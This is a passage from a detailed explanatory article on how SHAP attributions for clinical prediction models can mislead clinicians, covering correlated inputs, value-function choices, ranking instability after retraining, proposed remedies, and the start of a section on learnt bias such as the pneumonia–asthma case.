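# Misleading SHAP explanations in medicine: correlated inputs, biased models, uneven data and clinicians' treatment decisions

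## How SHAP divides a patient's predicted risk among the inputs

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining a predictive model's output. It splits one prediction, such as a patient's risk of dying in intensive care, into a number for each input. The inputs might include the patient's age, blood pressure and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of many very ill patients. Researchers and software makers use SHAP because accurate models are often too complicated to interpret directly. It is by far the most widely adopted technique of its kind in medicine, according to the review *Integration of Multi-Omics in AI-Based Models for Predictive Oncology* (2026).

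The concern about SHAP in medicine is that clinicians who see these numbers may treat the wrong thing or trust a wrong recommendation. This assumes that the numbers can mislead, that clinicians rely on them, and that patients get worse treatment as a result. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. For example, a mathematical proof that SHAP values can mislead is not evidence that patients get worse treatment.

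### What a clinician sees

A doctor in an emergency department who suspects a serious infection can order the Sepsis ImmunoScore along with a blood culture. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised this program, made by the company Prenosis, in April 2024. It takes up to 22 inputs from the patient's record and returns a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within 24 hours. Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* reproduces the FDA's decision summary, which includes a sample screen with a score of 92, "Very High", and two lists below it. "Parameters Increasing Risk of Sepsis" has a respiratory rate of 63 breaths a minute, a systolic blood pressure of 77, a temperature of 39.92 °C and four more. "Parameters Decreasing Risk of Sepsis" has platelets, creatinine, an age of 56 and a white cell count of 11.5. Research papers usually show the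 same kind of information as a bar chart, with bars pointing one way for inputs that raise the prediction and the other way for inputs that lower it.

In such a display, the patient's score equals the mean score in the data on which Prenosis trained the model plus the SHAP values of all the inputs. "Increasing risk" therefore means raising the score relative to that mean, which can look odd at the bedside. For example, a white cell count of 11.5 is slightly above the usual range and a familiar sign of infection, yet the display lists it among the inputs that decrease risk. One likely reason is that the mean comes from patients who all had a blood culture order, so raised white cell counts were probably common among them.

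### The formula, and one case worked through

SHAP uses a rule from game theory, published by Lloyd Shapley in 1953, for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It treats the inputs as the players and the prediction as the winnings. In principle, the calculation reveals the patient's values to the model one at a time and records how much the prediction changes at each step. The size of a step depends on which values came before it, so the calculation covers every possible order and averages the results. Lactate's SHAP value is the average change in the prediction when lactate is revealed.

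In symbols, Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write the value of input i as

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

Here d is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The last bracket is the change in the prediction when i is added to S, and the fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i.

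A made-up model predicts risk from two inputs, lactate and age. Its average prediction is 10%. For one patient, it predicts 18% when only lactate is known, 14% when only age is known, and 30% when both are known.

| Order in which the values become known | Lactate adds | Age adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first, then age | 18 − 10 = 8 points | 30 − 18 = 12 points |
| Age first, then lactate | 30 − 14 = 16 points | 14 − 10 = 4 points |
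| Average (the SHAP value) | 12 points | 8 points |

Lactate gets 12 points and age gets 8, and together they make up the whole rise of 20 points from 10% to 30%.

Lactate alone adds 8 points and age alone adds 4. The other 8 points appear only when the model has both values, because this model treats a high lactate as more dangerous at this patient's age. The formula splits those 8 points equally between the two inputs. Age therefore has a SHAP value of 8, but withholding age from the full prediction would lower it from 30% to 18%, a drop of 12 points. The two numbers differ because the bar for age averages its effect over situations, most of which differ from the patient's.

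Two inputs give four sets to evaluate, but 22 give more than four million, so software generally approximates the SHAP values. The ImmunoScore estimates them from 100 rounds of random simulation, with a fixed seed that makes the estimate repeatable but no more exact.

### Why this rule, and what it leaves open

SHAP became popular partly because of a theorem. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, looked at methods that express a prediction as a starting value plus one contribution per input. They asked for three properties:

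- Local accuracy: the contributions add up to the actual prediction.
- Missingness: an input that is absent gets zero.
- Consistency: if a model changes so that an input matters more, or just as much, whatever the other inputs are, its contribution does not fall.

Only the Shapley formula satisfies all three properties. The best-known alternative at the time was LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the predictions around one patient and reports its coefficients. With its usual settings, LIME can violate local accuracy or consistency. All such scores, including SHAP values, are called attributions.

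The theorem is valid and its properties are sensible, but it assumes that v(S) has already been defined. Most models cannot run on a half-empty record, so "the prediction when only lactate is known" is undefined until someone chooses how to fill in the other fields. The value function is the rule for doing this, and Sarpong and Commey say it is often the most consequential choice in the procedure.

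There are two main versions. Interventional SHAP keeps the known values and fills in the unknown ones from other patients, ignoring any correlation between the two. If the patient's lactate is very high and the blood pressure is "unknown", the software tries blood pressures from all sorts of patients, including those whose lactate was normal, and averages the predictions. Conditional SHAP fills in only values that are likely given the known ones, which for a very high lactate would mean more low pressures. With f for the model, x for the patient's values and X for those of a random patient, the two rules are:

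- Interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x for the inputs in S, X for the rest) ]
- Conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X), given that X equals x for the inputs in S ]

The conditional and interventional forms give the same values when the inputs are independent, but can differ when the inputs are correlated, as clinical measurements usually are. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values in the conditional form, then proposed assuming independence to simplify the computation. This simplification gives the interventional form, which is now the common one in the standard software. TreeSHAP, a fast version for models built from decision trees, can compute the interventional form or approximate the conditional one.

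The "other patients" are the background data, the group with which SHAP compares the prediction, and the analyst must choose them. The effect of this choice is easiest to see in a linear model, where an input's interventional SHAP value is the model's weight for that input times the difference between the patient's value and the background average. If a model adds 3 percentage points of risk per mmol/L of lactate and the patient's lactate is 4 mmol/L, lactate gets +6 points against background patients who average 2, but −3 points against an intensive care population that averages 5. Both values are correct for the same model and patient because they are comparisons with different groups.

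A SHAP value belongs to one prediction for one patient. Papers also rank the inputs over all patients, usually by averaging the sizes of their SHAP values and ignoring the plus and minus signs. Such a ranking gives no direction, so an input that raises the prediction for half the patients and lowers it for the other half can rank first. It also doesn't show which inputs mattered for a particular patient. *Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis* (2025) reports both kinds of result for a model that predicts death in intensive care. Over the whole cohort, the leading inputs were the ratio of C-reactive protein to albumin (a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.32), a bedside score called qSOFA (0.15) and the ratio of procalcitonin to white cells (0.12). For one patient with a predicted mortality of 0.84, a lactate of 4.1 was one of the inputs that raised the prediction, although lactate is not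 among the cohort's top three.

### Three readings of one bar

Suppose the bar for blood pressure is the longest on the chart. A clinician could take this to mean that the model's prediction depended heavily on blood pressure, that low blood pressure goes with sepsis among patients like this one, or that raising the blood pressure would improve the patient's chances. The first is a claim about the model, the second about a population and the third about a treatment, and any of them can be true while the others are false.

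Interventional SHAP aims to report what the model itself does, and an attribution that does this correctly is faithful. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) used survey data on 25,535 people to show the difference between the model and the population. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but left out body mass index. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index no credit, which correctly describes the model. Conditional SHAP gave it some credit because it correlates with inputs that the model did use.

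That makes conditional SHAP a partial guide to the second reading. In another test, Chen and colleagues took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Ranking the genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional SHAP. But conditional SHAP still divides up the model's prediction, so its values are wrong about patients where the model is.

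Raising a patient's age can lower the predicted risk even when older patients have higher SHAP values for age. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, imagine a doctor checking a heart disease prediction for a patient aged 43, whose age has a SHAP value of −0.22. The doctor sees on a plot that older patients have higher values and infers that the model would predict a higher risk if this patient were older. In one of their examples, the prediction fell when they raised the patient's age and held everything else fixed. Changing the age can also change the SHAP values of other inputs, such as chest pain on exercise, and the plot for age doesn't show those changes. The doctor's inference is safe only if the model is additive, meaning that each input has its own separate effect and no two of them interact. The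 lactate and age model above is not additive.

Treatment decisions need the third reading, which neither form of SHAP provides. For the patient with a score of 92, paracetamol would lower the temperature of 39.92 °C, and quite possibly the score, but would not treat the infection. Raising the systolic pressure of 77 may well help to save the patient. Both inputs appear under "Parameters Increasing Risk of Sepsis" as a result of the same calculation, which does not distinguish a symptom from a target for treatment.

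The signs of SHAP values can mislead in the same way. In an example from *cc-Shapley* (2026), a model predicts diabetes from blood glucose and whether the person has just eaten a carbohydrate-rich breakfast. The breakfast gets a negative value because the model rightly discounts a high glucose reading that the meal could explain. A patient would be wrong to take the negative value as dietary advice, since the breakfast does not protect against diabetes.

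The word "interventional" can be misleading here because it refers to changing the model's input, not treating the patient. The software replaces a number in the patient's record and runs the model again. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's own documentation by Dillon, LaRiviere, Lundberg and colleagues, warns against reading SHAP as a list of what to change in order to change outcomes. Some medical researchers take the same care. *An AI-driven model for risk stratification and prototype intervention mapping* (2026), a study of cognitive decline, treats walking speed as a strong predictor but notes that this is not evidence that making people walk faster would protect them.

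### Four terms for what can go wrong

Collinearity, a correlation between inputs strong enough that one can largely be predicted from the others, is very common in clinical data. *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues, 2023) reports it between high cholesterol and body mass index in a model of heart attacks. *A machine learning-based online prediction model for recurrence risk* (2026), on liver abscesses, reports it between septic shock and SOFA-2, a score of organ failure. Those two overlap almost by definition, because a patient in shock scores points for failing circulation. When inputs are collinear, the credit SHAP gives each one can depend heavily on the value function.

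Model bias is a systematic error that a model has learnt from how its data or labels came about. It can be a social bias, such as past under-treatment of one group, but it need not be. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, from a British research hub on causality in healthcare AI, describes a model that correctly labelled a brain scan as cancerous but relied on the eyeball instead of the tumour. A faithful explanation would point to the eyeball, and a doctor would notice the error. The error is harder to notice when the misused input is something like blood pressure, which seems a good reason for the prediction.

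Data heterogeneity means that patient groups, hospitals or periods differ in who is measured, how they are measured, and how inputs relate to outcomes. The ImmunoScore requires procalcitonin and C-reactive protein, two blood markers that the hospitals that supplied its training data did not routinely measure, so a laboratory measured them later from frozen samples. A hospital where doctors order procalcitonin only for patients they are worried about has different data, even if its machines are identical. In *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores*, Watson, Updike and colleagues (2026), several of whom are Prenosis employees, ran the unchanged model on patients from seven US hospitals. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It ranged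 from 0.71 to 0.84 across the hospitals.

Overreliance is following a model's advice when it is wrong. For example, a doctor might withhold antibiotics because the score is low when the patient has sepsis. A list of reasons under the score might make this error more or less likely. In its order on the ImmunoScore, the FDA (2024) listed "overreliance on the device or incorrect interpretation of device results" as a risk to health, alongside model bias and failure to generalise to the intended patients. To address overreliance and misinterpretation, it required labelling, a description of the device's technical characteristics, and an assessment of whether the intended users can interpret the results correctly.

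## Mathematical analysis: what correlated inputs do to SHAP values

A linear model with two inputs is enough to show what correlation does to SHAP values. Suppose a hypothetical model predicts risk from creatinine and urea, two blood tests of kidney function that usually rise together. Each result is expressed in standard deviations from its average, so 0 is an average result and 2 is a high one. The patient's results are d₁ for creatinine and d₂ for urea, the model's weights for them are b₁ and b₂, and the correlation between the tests is r. The patient's prediction minus the average prediction is then b₁d₁ + b₂d₂.

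### Two inputs, worked through

The Shapley formula uses the model's predictions when neither result is known, when only creatinine is known, when only urea is known, and when both are known. The prediction is 0 with neither result and b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ with both. Interventional and conditional SHAP give the same values for these two predictions and differ only when one result is known.

Interventional SHAP fills in the missing urea with values from randomly chosen patients, which average 0. Creatinine alone therefore gives b₁d₁, and urea alone gives b₂d₂. Creatinine adds b₁d₁ whether it comes first or second, so its SHAP value is b₁d₁.

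Conditional SHAP fills in the urea values that go with this creatinine. If the results follow a normal distribution, patients with a creatinine of d₁ have an average urea of r·d₁. Creatinine alone now gives b₁d₁ + r·b₂d₁, and urea alone gives b₂d₂ + r·b₁d₂. The steps for creatinine are:

- Creatinine first: it adds b₁d₁ + r·b₂d₁.
- Creatinine second: it adds b₁d₁ − r·b₁d₂, because urea has already brought in part of what creatinine would have told the model.

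The average of the two is creatinine's conditional SHAP value:

φ₁ = b₁d₁ + (r/2)(b₂d₁ − b₁d₂)

Urea's value is b₂d₂ + (r/2)(b₁d₂ − b₂d₁). The two correction terms cancel in the sum, so both versions add up to the same prediction.

Suppose r = 0.9 and the patient has a high result on both tests (d₁ = d₂ = 2). Model A uses only creatinine (b₁ = 1, b₂ = 0), and Model B uses only urea (b₁ = 0, b₂ = 1). Both predict 2 for this patient.

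| | Interventional: creatinine | Interventional: urea | Conditional: creatinine | Conditional: urea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, creatinine only | 2 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Model B, urea only | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

Conditional SHAP gives urea almost half the credit in a model that never uses it. Interventional SHAP describes each model correctly, but its explanation reverses completely between models A and B, which give this patient the same score. A doctor can't tell from the score that a slightly different training run could have produced the opposite chart. If the true risk depends equally on both tests, A and B are also equally accurate.

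Conditional SHAP can also produce bars when the prediction is exactly average. This happens with model A for a patient with an average creatinine (0) and a high urea (2). Interventional SHAP gives both inputs 0, while conditional SHAP gives urea +0.9 and creatinine −0.9. The conditional values are reasonable in one sense, because a high urea makes a high creatinine likely, and the actual creatinine is lower than expected. On a screen, though, it would look as if the urea had raised the prediction and the creatinine had lowered it, when the model uses only creatinine.

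### Why an unused input can get credit

This seems to break the dummy player axiom, one of the four axioms that uniquely determine the Shapley formula (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026, *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*). The axiom gives zero to a player who contributes nothing, and an input that the model ignores looks like such a player.

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) points out that the axioms apply to the value function v(S), not to the model. Under the conditional value function, knowing a patient's urea changes the expected creatinine and so the expected prediction, which means urea is not a dummy input. Which inputs count as contributing nothing therefore depends on the analyst's choice of value function.

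For an input with no weight, the formula above reduces to (r/2)·b₁d₂, so the undeserved credit grows in proportion to the correlation r and is largest for patients with extreme results. A simulation in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) shows the same pattern in a model that depends on only one of two inputs. As the correlation rises, the conditional values of the other input spread further from the ideal value of zero.

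When the model does use both inputs, correlation brings their SHAP values closer together. Chen and colleagues took a linear model with weights 1, 2 and 3 and a case where every input equals 1. With independent inputs, the SHAP values are 1, 2 and 3. If only the second and third inputs are correlated, with correlation r, their values are 2 + r/2 and 3 − r/2, so both approach 2.5 as r approaches 1. Chen and colleagues also found that estimates of conditional values converge more slowly at higher correlations, so the software needs the most computing when the choice of value function matters most.

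### Patients who could not exist

Interventional SHAP avoids the unearned credit by breaking the correlation, which means running the model on implausible combinations of inputs. In the kidney example, half of the urea values drawn at random are below average. Among real patients with a creatinine of 2, the expected urea is 1.8 with a standard deviation of about 0.44, so only about one in 55,000 would have a below-average urea. Half of the artificial patients used to calculate creatinine's SHAP value therefore have a combination of values that a hospital would almost never see.

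This does no harm in a linear model, because its weights are the same everywhere. But a tree ensemble or neural network had no training examples in that region, so its output there is extrapolation that nobody has checked, and it still goes into the SHAP values of an ordinary patient.

A developer could also exploit the difference between interventional and conditional SHAP values. *Challenges and Opportunities of Shapley values in a Clinical Context* (Ter-Minassian, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023) describes a result by Frye and colleagues that a developer can rewrite an unfair model in terms of inputs correlated with the sensitive one, without changing its predictions for realistic patients. The interventional values can then change drastically, while the conditional values change little.

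*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* proposes a compromise that keeps the interventional rule but queries the model only where real data lie. This method is less sensitive to correlation than some alternatives. But when the correlation reaches 0.99, the region of realistic patients is so thin that the method can behave much like conditional SHAP, including by giving credit to inputs the model doesn't use.

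### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have argued about this choice since about 2020. Janzing and colleagues defended the interventional version, arguing that explaining a model means asking what happens when someone sets its inputs. Aas and colleagues, and Frye and colleagues, developed conditional versions that preserve the correlations in the data. Chen and colleagues described the options as "true to the model" or "true to the data". Kumar and colleagues found faults with both, and critics cited such faults as a reason not to use Shapley values in safety-critical fields such as healthcare.

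Ter-Minassian and colleagues reply that the versions measure different things and that the harm comes from mixing them up. If some of a random patient's results are already set to those of the patient being explained, the interventional value of an input is roughly how much a disease model's prediction changes when that input is set too. The conditional value compares two groups of real patients. Both groups share some of the explained patient's characteristics, but only one also shares that patient's value for the input.

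Their clearest example is a model that recommends surgery only to men. Men are also more likely to be eligible for the operation, meaning that they would benefit from it, but the model ignores eligibility. Interventional SHAP gives eligibility zero and sex all the credit, which is what an auditor needs to see. Conditional SHAP gives some of the credit to eligibility. Suppose that half the patients are men and that 90% of men but only 10% of women are eligible. The average output is 0.5, and the output for an eligible man is 1. Knowing only that he is eligible raises the expected output to 0.9, because most eligible patients are men. Conditional SHAP therefore attributes 0.2 of the 0.5 rise to eligibility and 0.3 to sex, so the model appears to rely partly on medical need even though it uses only sex.

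Interventional SHAP is therefore the right choice for this kind of audit, but a zero value does not prove that a model is fair. Ter-Minassian and colleagues consider a model that recommends surgery only to eligible men and compute its SHAP values in an all-male cohort. Sex gets a value of zero because it never varies, although the model would not recommend surgery to any eligible woman. An input can also get a zero if it raises the prediction in some of the sets that the formula averages over and lowers it in others, so that the effects cancel. It would then be a mistake to drop the input from a risk score because its SHAP value for a patient is zero.

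They also object to calling interventional values "true to the model", since the values depend on the background data too. In another example, a model adds a cholesterol measure and a blood sugar measure, which have background averages of 0.5 and 1.5. A patient with zero on both gets −0.5 for cholesterol and −1.5 for blood sugar, although the model weights them equally. The objection to the phrase is fair, but it is less damaging to the method, which is designed to compare the patient with a background group.

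Ter-Minassian and colleagues recommend neither version for a doctor who must justify a decision. They point instead to causal variants, which need a diagram of what causes what.

### Why rankings change when a model is retrained

Suppose a hospital retrains its model every year and gets model A above one year and model B the next. No value function can give a ranking of the inputs that stays the same across both years and correctly describes both models.

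Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turned this observation into a theorem. It concerns rankings over all patients, such as those based on mean absolute SHAP values, and three properties that one might want:

- Faithful: if input j has a larger attribution than input k in a model, the ranking puts j above k.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
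- Complete: the ranking decides every pair, with no ties. (Other authors use "complete" for attributions that add up to the prediction.)

The one assumption is the Rashomon property. It holds if, for any two inputs j and k in a correlated group, the training procedure can produce one model in which j has the larger attribution and another in which k does.

Suppose a ranking is faithful, stable and complete. Because it is complete, it ranks one of the two inputs, j, above the other, k. Because it is stable, it keeps that order for every model. But by the Rashomon property, k has the larger attribution in some model, and a faithful ranking must put k first for that model. This is a contradiction, so no ranking can have all three properties.

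This result is not deep, and Caraker and colleagues say in an appendix that Arrow's theorem on voting is much deeper. The important question is when the assumption holds. They prove that it does if the two inputs are interchangeable in the data, including in how they relate to the outcome, and if swapping them in one possible model gives another possible model. The new model is equally accurate but exchanges the two inputs' attributions. If the training procedure has no built-in preference between the inputs, each order then comes up half the time.

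Real inputs are seldom perfectly interchangeable, and correlation alone does not make a ranking unstable. In data on 32,581 loans, the borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age mattered about three times as much, and their order stayed stable. The paper's subtitle, which says that no ranking can have all three properties "under collinearity", is therefore too broad. Rankings are at risk when inputs are both strongly correlated and similarly important.

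The theorem also covers conditional SHAP when the inputs have equal causal effects and symmetrical causal positions. In the kidney example, the conditional values go from 1.1 and 0.9 in model A to 0.9 and 1.1 in model B. The order flips, but the gap is only 0.2 instead of 2. A clinician comparing bar lengths would see this difference in size, but would not see it in a ranking. Caraker and colleagues also ran an experiment on whether conditional SHAP helps, but they used the interventional mode of the standard software, so their results are little evidence about it.

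### How lopsided a single model can be

The theorem doesn't show how large the effect is, so Caraker and colleagues turn to gradient boosting, a popular training method that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. When two inputs have correlation r, the first tree has to split on one of them. That input captures the signal the two share, which leaves only a fraction 1 − r² of the other input's variance for later trees to use.

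If this argument gives the number of splits each input gets over all the trees, and if attributions are proportional to splits, then the input chosen first gets 1/(1 − r²) times the attribution of the other, where r is their correlation. The ratio is 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9 and above 10 at 0.95, even if the inputs are equally informative.

Their own measurements are much lower. They trained models on simulated data with 10 inputs in two correlated groups and counted the splits:

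| Depth of trees | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, 1/(1 − r²) | 1.33 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| Measured, depth 1 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Measured, depth 3 | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Measured, depth 6 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| Measured, depth 10 | 2.25 | 2.28 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

The formula fails because a tree does not capture all of an input's signal. The single split in a tree of depth 1 captures at most 2/π, or about 64%, of the variance of a normally distributed input. Caraker and colleagues correct the ratio to 1/(1 − αr²), where α is the share captured. With a fitted α of 0.60, the corrected formula explains 89% of the variation for trees of depth 1. The fitted α drops to 0.30 for depth 3, and they found no good fit for depth 10. They describe these formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions. For the deeper trees that people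 use in practice, the measurements are a safer guide, and they show the favoured input getting up to about two and a half times as many splits as its correlated twin.

The ratio is different for other kinds of model. Lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to exactly zero, tends to keep one input from a correlated group and drop the rest, which makes the ratio infinite. In a random forest, the trees are trained independently, so different trees rely most on different inputs from the group, and the ratio approaches 1 as the forest grows. Caraker and colleagues derived both results but did not test them on data.

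They checked the mathematics in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. Their Lean code contains 305 theorems and lemmas. The impossibility theorem needs only the Rashomon property. The ratio for gradient boosting also depends on the assumed split counts, so Lean confirms only that the ratio follows from those counts. The table above shows how far real models depart from them. Lean also exposed two contradictions in an early version of the assumptions, but it did not check the experiments.

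### How often the order flips

The Wisconsin breast cancer data describe the cell nuclei in 569 tissue samples with 30 inputs, many of which measure nearly the same thing. For example, "worst" perimeter and "worst" area, which both come from the largest nuclei in a sample, have a correlation of 0.98. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models with different random seeds and ranked the inputs by mean absolute SHAP value. Worst perimeter and worst area switched order 48% of the time, close to the maximum of 50%. Mean area and mean concave points, which have a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, switched only 2% of the time.

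Of the 435 pairs of inputs, 162 (37%) flipped more than 10% of the time. This was partly because each seed also changed which samples were used for training and testing. With both sets fixed, the number fell to 102 (23%). For neural networks, the number was 380 (87%). Sampling error in the SHAP software explains little of the neural networks' instability. When Caraker and colleagues kept one network and recomputed its SHAP values 20 times with different background data, only 47 pairs (11%) were unstable, and a larger background sample reduced that to 18 (4%).

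A model already in use keeps the same ranking. Retraining on the same data also gives the same ranking if the software uses no random sampling in training. The ranking can change when the training data change. Fifty models trained with the same seed on different 80% subsets of the samples still had 45 unstable pairs.

To see how common the problem is, they repeated the exercise on 77 public datasets, with 20 models for each. They called a dataset unstable if any pair of inputs with a correlation above 0.5 had the less common order in more than 10% of the models. Fifty-two datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% among the rest.

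The 68% figure includes any dataset with even one flipping pair, even if that pair is at the bottom of the ranking where readers are unlikely to look, and a dataset with many inputs has many pairs that could flip. Caraker and colleagues call the figure a conservative lower bound because 20 models will miss most pairs whose true flip rate barely reaches 10%. But the test can also flag pairs whose true rate is below 10%. By their own calculation, a pair with a true rate of 5% crosses the threshold 7.5% of the time. If a dataset has 20 such pairs and they are independent, the chance that at least one crosses it is 79%. The survey therefore supports the claim that unstable pairs are common, but it is a poor guide to how many published rankings are wrong.

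The survey provides little evidence about medicine specifically. Six of its nine "healthcare-related" datasets were unstable, but the nine include one on software defects and one on whether chemicals biodegrade.

Clinicians usually see an explanation for one patient rather than a ranking over thousands. Caraker and colleagues argue that explanations of single cases are, on average, at least as unstable as such rankings, but this need not hold for every patient. In the kidney example, any linear model gives urea an interventional value of zero for a patient with high creatinine and exactly average urea, so creatinine never ranks below urea. In their most relevant test, Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income (r = 0.7) and trained 25 models. The main reason for refusal depended on the model for 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants. A patient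 could reasonably complain if their "top risk factor" changed in this way after a software update, but the study did not test patients.

### Two earlier limits

Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) had already proved that attributions can fail for a single model, with no retraining involved. They studied methods, including SHAP, whose values add up to the prediction and combine linearly across models. They proved that for sufficiently flexible models, such values can be no better than random guessing for some questions about the model's behaviour, such as whether a small increase in an input would raise the prediction. Caraker and colleagues summarise this as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist, which is wrong because Shapley values have both.

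Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) studied small functions of yes/no inputs, for which they could compute everything exactly. They called an input relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs whose values fix the prediction. In some of their functions, an irrelevant input has a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. These examples do not depend on correlated inputs, although papers on correlation often cite the result.

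These limits matter for what follows, because a method that deals with correlation does not thereby escape them.

### What each remedy gives up

**Averaging over retrained models.** Chance partly determines which correlated input a single model relies on most, so Caraker and colleagues train many models and average each input's mean absolute SHAP value across them. They call this DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP). Interchangeable inputs are then roughly tied, so the method gives up completeness. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models reduced the flip rate from 19% to 4%.

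Averaging worked less well on the hardest pair in the breast cancer data. The flip rate was still 45% with 10 models and 30% with 25. It fell to zero with 50, but the study had only 50 models, so every average of 50 was identical. The paper's formula for the number of models needed is 2.71 × σ²/Δ², where Δ is the true gap in importance between two inputs and σ is how much that gap varies from model to model. For this pair it gives about 120. Reporting a tie would be more sensible than training that many models to rank two nearly identical measurements.

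The larger problem is that the average no longer describes the model that produced the patient's score. If a hospital uses model A, which depends only on creatinine, and the average gives creatinine and urea equal importance, a doctor who suspects a laboratory error in the creatinine will greatly underestimate how much that error affects the score. Averaging suits a research paper about which inputs tend to predict an outcome. For checking a particular model, Caraker and colleagues recommend showing its own SHAP values with a warning about instability. Averaging also requires retraining the model, and a hospital that has bought a finished product often has no training data to do this.

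**Grouping correlated inputs.** Grouping gives creatinine and urea a single joint value. In the kidney example, that value is 2 for both models under both value functions, so the disagreement disappears. A statement like "poor kidney function raises this patient's risk" is also closer to how a doctor would put it. *Multicollinearity Correction and Combined Feature Effect in Shapley Values* (2020) notes that the grouped inputs no longer have separate importances. Someone must also decide which inputs to group, and a bad choice can hide what matters most. In the surgery example, a chart that grouped sex with eligibility would no longer show that the model relies on sex.

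A more drastic step is to remove redundant inputs before training. This makes the ranking more stable but produces a different model, which may predict less well if the removed inputs carried some information of their own.

*Corr-SHAP* (El Hamdi, Charaabi and colleagues, 2026) aims to compute conditional SHAP values efficiently. It approximates the inputs by a multivariate normal distribution and fills in unknown inputs with their expected values given the known ones. Like other SHAP software, it evaluates only a sample of the possible sets of inputs, but it samples sets more often when their members are not strongly correlated with each other, then reweights the results to correct for this. El Hamdi and colleagues prove a bound on the sampling error that shrinks as the inverse square root of the effective number of samples.

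The bound covers only the sampling error, not the error from the approximations made before sampling. A normal distribution fits blood pressure tolerably but doesn't fit chest pain type, which is a category. Using a single expected value in place of an input's distribution is exact only for linear models. A tree model may predict a low risk at the average creatinine and a high risk just above it, in which case the prediction for an average patient differs from the average prediction.

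El Hamdi and colleagues tried Corr-SHAP on diabetes data from 768 patients and heart disease data from 303. In the diabetes data, Corr-SHAP gave less credit to glucose than standard SHAP did and more to insulin and family history. They call this more clinically plausible, but nobody knows how much credit each input should get for these patients.

In one simulation by El Hamdi and colleagues, the outcome depends only on the first input, x₁, and three others are near-copies of it, with correlations of about 0.99. Corr-SHAP spread the credit over all four inputs. The other methods gave most of it to one input, which was x₁ for one method and either x₁ or x₂ for the rest. Giving nearly all the credit to x₁ is correct about what determines the outcome, and may be correct about the model too, but El Hamdi and colleagues count concentrating credit on one input against the other methods, calling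 it "feature collapse". Spreading the credit is defensible if the question is which inputs carry the information, as with any conditional method. It is hard to call that more "faithful", the word in the paper's title, if the word means reporting what the model does. The tests also don't show whether the values would stay similar after retraining, since they used only one model for each dataset.

The easiest remedy is to state which value function was used, which leaves the SHAP values unchanged. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they sort those of the main methods into five choices. The value function and the reference (here, the background data) matter most for SHAP. The other three concern methods that follow a path between two inputs, perturb the input locally, or pass a score back through a neural network. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item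 checklist so that papers report such choices along with their results.

They also cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A reader cannot tell whether two such explanations contradict each other or measure different things unless the assumptions behind them are stated. In the kidney example, a reader who had the assumptions would know that "urea: 0.9" came from conditional SHAP and so is not evidence that the model uses urea.

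However, readers must still interpret the disclosure. A statistician can work out what "interventional, with all admitted patients as background" implies for two correlated blood tests, but a doctor with a few minutes for the patient probably cannot. The wording that Caraker and colleagues suggest for correlated groups would serve the doctor better, since it tells the reader to treat the inputs as interchangeable contributors.

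## Causal analysis: what SHAP shows when the model has learnt a bias

Correlated inputs make it hard to divide the credit for a prediction, but SHAP can mislead even when it divides the credit correctly. If the model has learnt a bias, SHAP presents that bias in the same form as a medical finding. The best-known example concerns pneumonia and is older than SHAP.

### Asthma as a protective factor

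In the mid-1990s, a US project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients needed a hospital bed and which could safely stay at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one method produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the project's doctors suggested another reason, which was that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek care sooner.

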